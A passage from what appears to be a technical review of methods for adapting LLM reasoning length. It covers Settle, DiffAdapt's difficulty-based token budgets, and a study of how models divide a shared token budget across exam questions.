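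A fixed limit also did much worse than Settle. Cutting the original model off at 4,096 tokens gave 87.7% accuracy on MATH-500 with an average of 3,115 tokens, more than Settle used. Training on chains cut at their first stable answer gave 87.5% with 2,345 tokens, while a more aggressive version of Settle reached 93.7% with about as many tokens.

The effect on hard questions varied. Accuracy fell by 3.7 points on Minerva, where Settle cut reasoning the most, but rose by 3.8 on OlympiadBench. Some of that gain may come from the 16,384-token limit, which a model that stops sooner is less likely to reach. Brown and colleagues also note that time doesn't always fall as much as token count. With 32 problems running at once, total time fell by only 7%.

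### Choosing a strategy from estimated difficulty

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DiffAdapt*, leave the model itself unchanged. They train a small classifier to read the model's internal activations after it has processed a question and choose one of three strategies:

| Strategy | Token limit | Opening of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40% of the maximum | Solve directly and double-check |
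| Normal | 100% | Work through clear steps |
| Hard | 50% | Outline the main method and save resources |

Each problem's training label depends on how many of ten sampled answers are correct and on the model's average uncertainty about its next token. For Qwen3-4B, a problem is "hard" if fewer than 65% of the answers are correct, "normal" if at least 88% are correct and uncertainty is low, and "easy" otherwise. The "easy" label is meant for simple problems on which the model is usually right but unusually uncertain, a combination that Liu and colleagues interpret as a sign of overthinking.

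With Qwen3-4B, DiffAdapt used 22.4% fewer tokens than applying the Normal strategy to every question, and with two 7B models it used about 10% fewer. Accuracy was similar or better.

DiffAdapt varies effort with difficulty, but it gives hard questions less, on the grounds that they usually exceed the model's abilities. This agrees with the marginal-gain rule for questions the model has almost no chance of solving, but DiffAdapt also counts a question as hard if the model gets it right half the time. When Qwen3-4B used the Hard strategy on every question, it solved 14 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, compared with 18 under the Normal strategy, and saved only 5% of the tokens. On AIME 2025 it solved 12 instead of 16 and saved 23%. The main results are averages over several benchmarks, which can hide such losses. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that tight limits can reduce accuracy on hard problems,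 and suggest using the Normal strategy when the classifier is unsure.

They also estimate that perfectly choosing a strategy for each question would raise Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GPQA from 50.5% to 70.2%. But this estimate counts a question as correct if any of the three strategies answers it correctly, which amounts to allowing three guesses at a multiple-choice question. It also assigns a question to the Easy strategy, which uses the least compute, if all three fail. This inflates the paper's figure that 82.3% of problems do best with the Easy strategy.

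### One budget for a whole exam

These methods all treat one question at a time. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* tests whether models can divide effort among several questions on their own. Models took exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions with stated point values and had one token budget for each exam. They could skip questions or take them in any order. The study tested DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro and five smaller models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families.

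The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given (the correlation between a question's position and the order in which a model worked on it averaged 0.68). They spent fewer tokens on later questions, and the drop was steeper in longer exams (the correlation between position and tokens was −0.17 with 5 questions and −0.48 with 20). Harder questions got somewhat more tokens in short exams, but hardly more in long ones. The correlation between a question's point value and its tokens averaged no more than 0.11 at any exam length.

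When given 20 questions, the five smaller models did substantial work on only 40% of them on average. In one set of ten-question exams, the models used 32% of their tokens on questions they had failed even when given each one alone with a limit of 40,960 tokens.

When all questions were worth the same and came in random order, the smaller models' average scores ranged from 15.5% for the 7B R1 model to 27.7% for the 14B one, with Qwen3-32B at 27.6%. Order mattered most for the strongest models, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. In exams where easy questions were worth the most, they scored about 16 and 19 points lower, respectively, when the hardest questions came first than when the easiest did. The smaller models mostly scored about the same either way.

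The study also compared the shared budget with an equal split, in which the model answered each question separately with its own share of the tokens. With 5 questions, the models scored 2.6 points higher on average under the shared budget, but with 20 questions they scored 5 points lower, and all seven did worse. Part of this loss may come from having many questions in one prompt, which can lower accuracy by itself.

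A planning prompt told the models that questions differ in difficulty and asked them to allocate the budget wisely. The table shows its effect on 20-question exams. An order correlation of 1 means a model worked through the questions strictly in the order given.

| Model | Questions worked on | With planning | Order correlation | With planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 7B | 38% | 58% | 0.88 | 0.67 |
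| R1-Distill 14B | 46% | 69% | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34% | 46% | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40% | 53% | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-32B | 44% | 43% | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 23% | 33% | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 29% | 27% | 0.68 | 0.83 |

Planning led most models to work on more questions, but it didn't direct their effort to the more valuable ones. A hint that they could skip questions helped the smaller models about a third as much as planning did. A suggestion to recheck answers slightly reduced the number of questions they worked on. On exams about the output of short Python functions, planning made little difference.

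Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each question separately, so a model never practices giving up on one question to save tokens for another. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* cites one method that does train this, ROI-Reasoning. It teaches a model to solve or skip questions under a shared token limit, though still in a fixed order.
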